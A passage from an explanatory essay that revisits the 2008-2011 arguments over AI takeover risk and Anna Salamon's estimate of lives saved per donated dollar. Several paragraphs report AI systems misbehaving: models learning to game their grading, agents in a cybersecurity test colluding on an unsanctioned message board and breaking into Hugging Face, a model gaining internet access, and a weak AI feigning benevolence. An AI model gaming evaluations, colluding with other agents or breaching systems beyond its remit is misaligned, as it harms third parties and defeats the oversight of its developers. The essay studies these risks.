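Hanson's argument about leaks has held up better. Companies can copy some of a stronger model's ability without seeing its code by training their own model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quoted an unnamed American official saying that Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, the leading companies have found it hard to keep their gains to themselves,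 which was UberTool's plan, though they use some models internally that outsiders can't buy.

Both men were arguing about a different kind of AI from today's. Yudkowsky imagined a program that could read and rewrite its own source code. One reader objected in the comments that the code of a working AI would probably be short and already well optimised. The reader expected its mind to consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients, which it might understand no better than people understand their own brains. This is much like how developers build AI now, using a fairly short program to adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well on an enormous amount of data. The finished model cannot simply read through those numbers and correct them.

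To improve itself, such an AI would mostly have to design a better training run, and somebody would have to provide the chips, electricity and time. This makes an intelligence explosion in a basement much less plausible than it seemed in 2008. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected a surplus of hardware when somebody found the right program, but today's developers are short of it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, and attributes the gap to a shortage of good chips. That gap would hardly matter if software were the only bottleneck.

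In some ways, the change did not favour the sceptics. Yudkowsky has since said that AI of this kind scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. It did so without first learning to rewrite itself, so AI may become dangerous without an intelligence explosion. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a later round of the debate, in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano took the gradualist side. Christiano is now among the people most worried about an AI takeover.

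### Would an AI without a safety proof kill everyone?

Ben Goertzel disputed the third claim, about what an uncontrolled explosion would do. He had been the institute's director of research, though he wrote that the only research he directed there was OpenCog, his own AI project. His essay was a reply to readers sympathetic to the institute who, in October 2010, had filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One had told him that building an AI without being completely sure it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust.

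By the institute's "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Since he could not find a formal version of the argument, he put one together himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into values that leave people out.
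- Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" (sudden, runaway self-improvement) is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises and found the one about random minds reasonably plausible, but he disagreed with the others. He considered human values fairly robust because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He did not think anyone could yet estimate the odds of what would follow a takeoff. He complained that the institute had shown that something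 scary was possible and then treated it as likely.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions about physics hold, and physicists revise those. The proof also needs an exact statement of the goal, and nobody knows how to turn "be good to people" into mathematics. Goertzel had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow such a proof, but it would need far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would be partly unpredictable.

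He proposed instead that developers build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. Humanity could then decide what to do next with much better knowledge. In the meantime, he worried more about cruel people using early AIs than about AIs acting on their own. He also thought delay would harm people, because advanced AI could cure diseases.

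Readers on LessWrong answered him point by point. Several thought he had misunderstood what was fragile about human values. They saw the main difficulty as getting those values into a machine, and later drift as a secondary worry. Another compared a self-improving AI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in untested situations, and argued that nobody can safely run a test that might violate the requirement "do not kill everyone". Unlike the argument about random minds, this one applies even to engineers who are trying to build something good.

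Goertzel had left open whether great intelligence brings empathy. One reader went further and argued that a truly intelligent AI would cooperate with people because the gains from trade might go on forever. Others cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that a skilled party can gain by trading even with someone who is worse at everything. For example, a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one and spend the time on law. The reply was that the principle compares trading only with leaving the other party alone, so it does not answer Salamon's point that an AI could create better trading partners for itself.

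One reader agreed that a complete proof was out of reach, but saw many options between waiting for one and hoping for the best. He complained that AI researchers were publishing everything and taking no precautions. Goertzel and the institute later moved somewhat closer to agreement. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins by listing points on which the two men agreed, including that powerful technology has put humanity on a risky course. Goertzel also called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, but he still did not accept that it probably would.

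### What happened when people ran the experiment

Developers have followed the first half of Goertzel's plan. They built early systems, released them and studied how they behave without waiting for a proof, and none has arrived. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) described the company's new "safety cases", arguments from evidence that a model is safe enough to use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's inner workings has proven difficult, and that his team would concentrate on work that would produce results sooner. Goertzel was right about proofs, but his hope that humanity would then pause and choose the next step together has held up less well, since companies have kept building stronger models while they study the current ones.

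Experiments have not been reassuring about AI systems' goals. In November 2026 Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (Forbes Australia, November 2026), he fears that models are learning to game the grading, because training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people.

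A model trained on human writing can usually describe what people want quite well, but Christiano worries about which behaviour the training strengthens. If deceiving the grader scores as well as helping the user, training doesn't favour helping.

That July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Omohundro's chess robot grabs resources because they help it win, and these agents broke into a company's computers for a similar reason. The case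 is good evidence that agents can take harmful steps their developers never asked for in pursuit of a harmless-looking goal, but it provides much less evidence about whether such agents could defeat humanity.

Some prominent researchers remain unconvinced, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that nobody will hand important decisions to a system that has not proved itself in less important ones, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail those earlier tests. The Hugging Face attack gives them some support, because the agents misbehaved during an evaluation and people found out. But their argument assumes that a system shows its faults while the stakes are low. Yudkowsky and colleagues denied this in 2010, when they warned that a weak AI with bad goals would do best to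 act benevolent. Test results are also a less reliable guide to a model that has learned to game its tests. The mechanism behind the third claim therefore has much better support than it had in 2010, but its probability is still a matter of judgement.

### Was it too early to worry?

Many AI researchers in 2009 had no detailed objection to the argument but thought superintelligence was too far off to bother with. The best record of that view is a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members of the study, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. None came from the Singularity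 Institute or Bostrom's group.

The panel's members split into three groups, covering the pace of AI and the fear of losing control, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and phone, nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. The panel presented highlights on 15 July at IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference in Pasadena, and its chairs published an interim report in August.

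Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention back to shorter-term problems. Horvitz and Selman said they did not feel the urgency of the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. Those biologists had met during a moratorium, soon after a sudden advance, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

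The panel took parts of the subject seriously. Its members agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could estimate how likely one was. Members also had concerns that now look far-sighted, about malicious software that could learn and reason, machines that simulate feelings, and who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake.

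The report has a serious gap as evidence against the institute's argument. It recommended sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not set out that rationale, and a LessWrong user who later came across the report complained that he could find no justification for the panel's position. The only apparent reason was that progress had been slow. The report is still good evidence of what leading researchers believed, and a donor in 2010 could reasonably have given their opinion some weight.

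That reason did not last. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had found outside warnings too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) turned the panel's one-year study into a permanent programme.

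In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why he doubted Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. He argued that when a question is too hard, researchers should look for an easier one that they would have to answer first anyway, and that human-level AI had plenty of those. He added that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. He had worked on AI himself, including on a team of football-playing robots, and had learned a great deal about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia.

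Aaronson also questioned how strange a superintelligence could be. Above a low threshold, every computer can imitate every other, though it may run faster or slower. He suspected that the same was true of minds, and that people could therefore understand a superintelligent future by replaying it in extreme slow motion. Even if he was right, a mind that people can understand only in slow motion can still outmanoeuvre them.

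Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. Vassar added that people had achieved a few goals through centuries of steady work, but essentially none through millennia of it.

Later events support Yudkowsky's reply much more than Aaronson's guess. Aaronson had used famous theorems as examples of peaks whose distance nobody could judge from below. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Aaronson described a new algorithm for a decades-old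 open problem in his own field. The researchers who published it wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and Aaronson said that such use of AI had become standard.

Hanson objected for longer. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the money for something else in the meantime. His argument allows for a short wait, so fast progress does not refute it. But it depends on someone noticing when to stop waiting, and the AAAI panel shows how badly a group of experts could judge that.

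### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and then wrote the careful statement of the argument that Goertzel could not find in the institute's own work. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, regretted that academics had mostly ignored the idea and left it to internet forums and popular books. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

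1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that it holds unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These long timescales make the argument much easier to defend than the claim that a small project could produce superintelligence over a weekend. They also make it less useful for fundraising, because a danger that may be two hundred years away gives donors no obvious reason to give now.

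Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should eventually be able to produce it on purpose. He added that they might also copy a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. For the second premise, he argued that people would probably create AI by a method they could then improve. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not lead to more intelligent children. With a learning program, however, designers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

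The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never gets much above 21 percent. Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious technical obstacle. He still found the thesis plausible, partly because small differences between people seem to have large effects on what they can design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing important.

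He also noticed that the result depends on how one measures intelligence. If the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's index, where a steady rise could mean steady or accelerating progress in the things people care about, depending on how much progress each point represents.

Chalmers then showed that the argument could do without "intelligence". It needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that matter, such as science or war. If the link were weak, an explosion in programming ability would be much less important. Tests of today's models suggest that their abilities are less closely linked than people's are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people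 find easy. The best five got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Most of the errors were in visual perception. This unevenness makes it hard to say when AI reaches human level, and hard to score Chalmers's forecasts. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

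He thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would decide not to continue. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy had told him that the US government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. But in September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Reason criticised it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The bill has not become law.

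Chalmers contrasted two views of how rationality relates to values. David Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could have any goals. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral, in which case an intelligence explosion would bring a morality explosion. The Singularity Institute had started out in 2000 with what was in effect Kant's view and later moved to Hume's. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. His example of a dangerous AI was one that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. Hanson had suggested that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share our values, but Chalmers answered that a much more powerful AI would have little incentive to obey our laws.

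He thought a provably Friendly design was a good ideal but doubted that one would be the first to succeed. He also saw that the problem would be harder if AI came from learning, because programmers can write a goal directly into a program but can only reward a learning system for certain actions and hope that the right values result. Developers went on to use learning, and Christiano's warning is about what those rewards have produced.

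Chalmers's practical advice was to build early AIs inside simulated worlds, observe them from outside and tell them as little as possible about people. He thought a superintelligence would get out anyway, and that human texts alone would teach it enough psychology to persuade someone to release it, but he hoped that isolation would work for weaker systems. Developers have since done nearly the opposite, training language models on human texts and selling them as agents that can use the internet. OpenAI began to isolate its most capable models more strictly only after one of them gained limited internet access during research. OpenAI (November 2026) says it paused training and evaluation of those models from 20 September to 1 October, and now trains them with no live connection.

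## How was the risk turned into an estimate of lives saved per dollar?

Donors who accepted the whole argument about self-improving AI still needed to know how much their money would reduce the danger, and whether it would do more good elsewhere. If no charity could change the outcome, even a 50 percent chance of extinction would be no reason to donate.

The usual tool for this comparison is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For a gift that might prevent extinction, the calculation is short:

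lives saved per dollar = (fall in the probability of extinction × lives at stake) ÷ cost

Suppose spending $1 million would cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. With 7 billion people alive, that fall of one in 10,000 means an expected 700,000 lives saved, or 0.7 lives per dollar. The answer would be the same if the chance fell from 50 percent to 49.99 percent, because the estimate depends only on the size of the fall.

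The 700,000 lives saved are an expected value. The money has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise changes nothing. A donor who cares only about expected lives saved should value this gift the same as one that is certain to save 700,000 people, though many donors would much prefer the certain one.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

The number of lives at stake depends on whether future people count. Nick Bostrom gave the largest figures in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a philosophy paper that began by estimating how many possible lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He assumed that each of the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support 10 billion people. That makes 10^23 people at any one time, so every second of delay loses about 10^14 possible lives. If minds could run on computers powered by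 the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second, or 10^38 a century.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, even though these numbers look like a case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion years. He recognised that speed matters much more to people who care only about those already alive, because everyone now living would die during a long delay, before the benefits arrive.

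Bostrom's paper did not estimate the cost of reducing the risk. Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) did so for asteroids. It considered a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting them, and assumed that the system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction by asteroid over the next century. Matheny based the length of the human future on *Homo erectus*, which lasted about 1.8 million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 years, which would leave 1.6 million. With a population of 10 billion, that makes 16 million billion years of life. Lowering the chance of losing them by half a millionth would save an expected 8 billion years of life, at a cost of $2.50 each.

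Almost all of that value comes from future people. If only the 7 billion people alive at about that time count, half a millionth of them is 3,500, and the same system costs about $5.7 million per life saved. Matheny's conclusion would then be unremarkable, since rich countries already pay similar amounts per life saved for road safety and clean air.

A donor can also give future people less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today counts as much as about 2.3 million lives 300 years from now, or as Bostrom's 10^38 lives about 1,800 years from now. But the same rate gives the next generation only a quarter of the weight of this one, which few parents would accept.

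Without a discount, Bostrom's numbers dominate the formula. Reducing extinction risk by one in a billion, with 10^23 lives at stake, would save a hundred trillion lives in expectation. Any effect on extinction, however small or poorly supported, would then outrank every ordinary charity. Critics connected this problem with Pascal's mugging.

### Salamon's calculation

Anna Salamon's estimate did not depend on those future people. Salamon gave the first and last talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference that usually drew over 800 people, according to MIRI's list of its talks, *Singularity Summit*. Much of the closing talk, *How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation*, was about making decisions in general. The New Atlantis's blog (2009) reported Salamon's complaint that people act out of habit or to fill a role, when a little arithmetic would help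 them reach their goals. Salamon's example was people who spend four years in medical school without comparing salaries first, and the blogger found all this a "strangely long wind-up".

The calculation itself multiplied four probabilities. A LessWrong reader set them out in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post inspired by the talk:

- The chance that people eventually build AI, if nothing else kills them first, is 80 percent.
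- The chance that AI without safeguards will kill everyone is 80 percent.
- The chance that people manage to create safeguards is 40 percent.
- The chance that current work will save us is 30 percent.

The product is 7.7 percent, which both accounts of the talk give as 7 percent. The New Atlantis called this figure the risk from AI and guessed that Salamon meant a 7 percent chance of the world ending, but the LessWrong reader understood it as the chance that current work would save the world.

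The arithmetic shows that the LessWrong reader was right. The 7 percent is the part of the danger that current work would remove, which is what the formula needs. Its calculation includes multiplying by the chance that safeguards succeed, which would be wrong in an estimate of the chance of disaster. Salamon's figures give a 64 percent chance that people build an AI that would kill everyone without safeguards, and a 60 percent chance that they then fail to create safeguards, so the risk of extinction from AI is about 38 percent.

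Seven percent of 7 billion people is 490 million lives. To turn this into advice, Salamon divided it by the time and money the work would take. Salamon estimated that half a day of a person's time would save "something like 800 lives", and that $100 of funding would save the same number, or eight lives per dollar.

These rates show roughly how much work Salamon had in mind. At 800 lives per half-day, saving 490 million lives would take about 612,000 half-days, or about 1,200 years of full-time work. At eight lives per dollar, it would cost about $61 million. The two totals agree if a year of work costs $50,000, a plausible salary for a young researcher at a charity in 2009.

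### Was it an estimate for the institute?

In 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel, a critic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed the figure as eight lives saved per dollar donated to MIRI and attributed it to Salamon. MIRI's defenders objected on LessWrong that Salamon had estimated the value of making AI turn out well, and that MIRI was studying only one way to do that. Kruel's defenders answered that the number had been on a slide, so Salamon had not misspoken.

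The estimate was about work on the risk in general. Salamon said "per $100 of funding" without naming an organisation, and $61 million would have funded the institute for more than a century at about $500,000 a year. Kruel's version therefore attributed to Salamon a claim about one charity that was not in the talk.

It was an easy mistake, though. According to The New Atlantis, Salamon ended by urging the audience to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, which was sympathetic enough to borrow the figures, also treated the 7 percent as describing the institute's own work. Few other organisations worked on the problem in 2009, so a listener who wanted to act on the number would naturally have donated to the institute.

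Salamon had warned the audience, "Don't trust this calculation too much", and advised them to recalculate more carefully if the stakes might be high. But Salamon also presented the bargain as robust, because many people had discussed it with Salamon and a slower arrival of AI would lower the estimate only about tenfold. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director during the later dispute, rejected the claim of robustness. Salamon then agreed with him, saying that the issue seemed more complicated than it had in 2009 and that Salamon's estimate of what a donation achieves was lower, "though still high".

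The estimate of eight lives saved per dollar is an average over $61 million of work across the whole field. Even if it is correct, the next dollar could save more or fewer. If the benefit grew only with the square root of spending, for example, the last dollar would save half as many lives as the average dollar. A donor to one organisation also needs to know whether its work is better or worse than the rest of the field's.

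### What eight lives per dollar implies

If the institute spent $500,000 in a year and achieved Salamon's average, it would save 4 million expected lives, or one in 1,750 of the 7 billion people alive. To do that, a year's work by a handful of people would have to cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.06 percentage points.

In 2011 one LessWrong reader did a similar calculation and got roughly one in 2,000. He wrote that this "doesn't sound obviously crazy", but that it was higher than he would assign to an organisation just because it claimed to reduce extinction risk. Another reader thought it was in line with his own estimates. Stated as a probability, the claim sounds less absurd than eight lives per dollar, but people have little feeling for probabilities this small. One in 1,750 and one in 175,000 both sound small, yet the second would mean $12.50 per life instead of 12.5 cents.

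*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another LessWrong essay, reached a similar result with a different model. It assumed that one randomly chosen AI researcher would determine the fate of humanity. It put the risk from AI at 10 percent and supposed that 30 percent of researchers did not take safety seriously but could be persuaded to. Multiplying these figures by a further factor of one in a hundred, then dividing by $100,000 for a year of a graduate student's work, gave a risk reduction of three in a billion per dollar.

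The essay calls the result "so enormous that I'm instantly suspicious of the model" and points out, for instance, that researchers work in groups. It gives a figure of a little over two lives saved per dollar, but three in a billion of 7 billion people is 21, about ten times as many. Such an error is easy to make and hard to notice when nobody has an independent idea of what the answer should be.

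The table below starts from Salamon's eight lives per dollar and changes one input at a time. The cost is the $61 million implied by the talk. The last column stops at 100 percent in the first four rows because a probability cannot be higher.

| Input | Starting figure | Lives per dollar if the input is ten times lower | Lives per dollar if it is ten times higher, or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People eventually build AI | 80% | 0.8 | 10 |
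| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% | 0.8 | 10 |
| People manage to create safeguards | 40% | 0.8 | 20 |
| Current work will save us | 30% | 0.8 | 27 |
| Lives at stake | 7 billion | 0.8 | 80 |
| Cost of the work | $61 million | 80 | 0.8 |

No single tenfold error makes the gift look bad, which helps explain why Salamon thought the bargain was robust. Saving a life still costs only about $10 if all four probabilities are three times too high, and $1,250 if they are all ten times too high.

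For comparison, GiveWell estimated in 2009 that VillageReach, which helped to deliver vaccines and medical supplies in poor countries, would save lives for under $1,000 each. Four tenfold errors are therefore enough to make what seems the most cost-effective use of money in history no better than a fairly good ordinary charity. Errors of that size are possible when nobody has any data, and a person who makes all four guesses can be biased by hope in the same direction each time. The probabilities in the table could also be too high by a much larger factor than they could be too low.

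In light of later events, the estimate's 80 percent chance that people would eventually build AI looks low. The 30 percent chance that current work would save us looks too high, at least for the institute's share of that work. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development, which would be strange if its early research had been likely to solve the safety problem.

### Could a gift do harm?

Multiplying probabilities can make a benefit very small but never turns it into a loss. The author of *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* thought this was the more serious gap. He imagined two ways in which intelligence might work:

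- In the "clean" world, intelligence is a definite quantity, like the number of neutrons in a reactor, and people can prove things about it. He gave this a 20 percent chance.
- In the "messy" world, intelligence depends on its surroundings, as fitness does in evolution, and an AI has to learn by experiment as well as by proof. He gave this 60 percent.

The remaining 20 percent covered everything else. For the clean world, he kept Salamon's 7 percent and multiplied it by the chance of being in that world, which gave 1.4 percent. For the messy world, he imagined a similar institute working on messy AI and lowered the probabilities to 70, 80, 30 and 20 percent. He rounded their product to 3 percent and multiplied it by the 60 percent chance of being in that world, which gave 1.8 percent. He regarded the two results as practically equal, given how rough the inputs were.

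But if AI turned out to be messy, a gift to the institute might cause more deaths than it prevented. He believed that the institute was working on clean AI and discouraging work on messy AI. Fewer people would then have studied how to make messy AI safe, and an unfriendly one would be more likely.

He did not estimate this harm. On his own figures, it would cancel the 1.4 percent benefit if the institute's influence raised the risk of extinction in the messy world by about 2.3 percentage points, since 60 percent of 2.3 is 1.4. Both that increase and the 7 percent chance of saving the world assume that a small charity can have a lot of influence, so anyone who accepts the 7 percent has to take seriously that the institute could do comparable damage.

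Readers replied that the two kinds of research could coexist. One pointed out that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber took ideas from both. Another argued that most academics already worked on messy AI, so an extra unit of work on clean AI was probably worth more. The response was that very few of those academics were trying to make messy AI *Friendly*, and that most were "charging forward recklessly". Later developments support this response, because today's AI is much closer to messy AI than to clean AI, and researchers had to develop most of their safety methods for it later.

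Other readers attacked the whole exercise. One called a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" "entirely devoid of content" and preferred a rough comparison with similar cases, because a long chain of reasoning makes it easier for people to delude themselves. Somebody else had built a calculator with Salamon's numbers as its defaults, and found that almost any research on existential risk gave huge returns. That is encouraging for a fundraiser, but if the formula favours asteroid defence, pandemic research and AI safety by enormous margins over ordinary charity, donors still have to choose among them, and rough guesses are least useful for that choice.

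### Should a low prior defeat the number?

In 2011, two LessWrong readers argued more carefully about how much to trust such a figure. One of them, a sceptic, appealed to Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with a prior (a degree of belief held before seeing the evidence) and adjusts it in light of the evidence. The sceptic argued that very few uses of a dollar save eight lives, so the prior for such a claim should be low and it would take a lot of evidence to overcome it. Somebody who believed every sketchy argument with an extreme conclusion would often be wrong, the sceptic said, and asked why this argument was different.

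The other reader did not share that prior. He could imagine many worlds in which a small effort has a disproportionate effect, and they did not seem especially unlikely to him. He agreed that claims of unusual effectiveness deserve suspicion, but wanted the reasons spelled out so that people could see how strongly those reasons applied here. He also wrote that nobody can "appeal to Nature" for failing to provide a sufficiently rigorous warning, since a danger could be real even if the only evidence for it was poor.

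The sceptic estimated that all the research in the world, with unlimited funding, might cut existential risk by about 1 percent. He worried that even this was too generous, because people are bad at estimating small probabilities. The other reader doubted that anyone could be that sure humanity has so little control over its future.

The sceptic's figure of 1 percent does less to undermine the case for giving than he seems to have thought. One percent of 7 billion people is 70 million lives. The world could spend $70 billion to achieve that reduction before the average price reached $1,000 per life, and in 2011 it was spending almost nothing on the problem. His stronger point was about evidence. If nobody can distinguish a 1 percent reduction from one of a hundredth of a percent, a donor can't use the formula to tell whether $70 billion would be a bargain or a waste.

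### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, worked out this kind of scepticism mathematically in an August 2011 essay about charity in general, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He objected to choosing whichever option has the highest expected value on a rough estimate. Someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit might also guess wildly that the same $1,000 would save two lives through medical research. This method would favour the research, because it ignores how much less reliable that guess is.

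Even when estimates are honest and unbiased, meaning they are too high no more often than too low, the highest ones will still tend to be too high. Somebody who picks the charity with the highest of a hundred rough estimates will probably pick one whose estimate contains a large error in its favour.

Karnofsky's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose that before looking at a charity, a donor thinks its value lies somewhere on a bell curve with mean m and spread s (the standard deviation, so that about two-thirds of charities fall within one spread of the mean). The donor then gets an estimate x, whose errors follow a bell curve with spread e. The best combined guess is an average of the two, with more weight on whichever is more precise:

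adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

For example, the prior might have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, where 0 stands for a typical use of the money, and an option might be estimated at 100 with an error spread of 10. The top of the formula is then 0 + 100/100 = 1, and the bottom is 1 + 1/100 = 1.01. The adjusted value is about 0.99, so an option that looked 100 units better than a typical one is worth only about one unit more.

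The adjusted value depends heavily on the quality of the estimate. If careful research reduced the error spread from 10 to 1 and the estimate stayed at 100, the adjusted value would rise to 50. If the error spread were 100, as large as the estimate, the adjusted value would fall to 0.01. An estimate of 10 with an error spread of 10 would give 0.1, ten times as much. When errors grow in proportion to the estimate, claiming that more lives are at stake eventually makes a charity less persuasive to a donor who adjusts estimates this way.

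This is a better explanation than a general distrust of big numbers for why somebody might think AI is dangerous and still not act on Salamon's estimate. It also fits Salamon's advice to recalculate when the stakes are high, because it shows how much a better calculation could change the answer.

The bell curve is the weakest part of Karnofsky's example. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the prior probability that a charity is really worth 100 has more than two thousand zeros after the decimal point, so the donor has practically ruled out an outstanding charity before looking at one. The eradication of smallpox is a reason to be less strict. The campaign cost about $300 million and ended a disease that was killing about two million people a year when the campaign intensified in 1967. If it prevented that many deaths each year for thirty years, it cost roughly $5 per life saved.

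The donor can allow for such cases by stating the prior in powers of ten. Suppose the donor expects a good charity to save a life for about $1,000, but thinks the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Salamon's estimate is eight lives per dollar, and the donor thinks it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If m, s, x and e are measured in powers of ten, the prior is −3 with a spread of 1, and the estimate is 0.9 with an error spread of 2. The formula gives about −2.2, or one life for every $170. This is only an illustration, and the spreads are guesses too.

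For that donor, work on AI risk is about six times as good as the $1,000 charity, compared with 8,000 times as good using Salamon's figure. A sixfold advantage is still a reason to give, but even a well-studied charity's estimate can be wrong by that much. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer told readers that $200 could save a life. Within a few years, GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, one of its best charities, had reached $1,600 per life.

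## What did the appeals of 2009 and 2010 tell donors?

The first of the Singularity Institute's two main appeals in these years offered donors "unusually good philanthropic returns", and the second, a year later, offered an "extraordinary chance to make a difference". Neither gave a figure for the benefit, such as Salamon's eight lives per dollar. The first appeal mentioned human extinction twice, but the second did not mention it.

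Both were matching challenges, like the institute's two earlier drives, which Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had backed:

| Drive | Dates | Matching money on offer | Sponsors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 Singularity Challenge | 20 December 2005 – 19 February 2006 | $100,000 | Thiel | Reached its goal |
| 2007 Matching Challenge | Opened May 2007 | $200,000 | Thiel | Apparently fell short |
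| 2010 Singularity Research Challenge | 23 December 2009 – 28 February 2010 | $100,000 | Edwin Evans and four others | Reached its goal on the last day |
| Tallinn–Evans Challenge | 21 December 2010 – 20 January 2011 | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Reached its goal |

### The drives of 2006 and 2007

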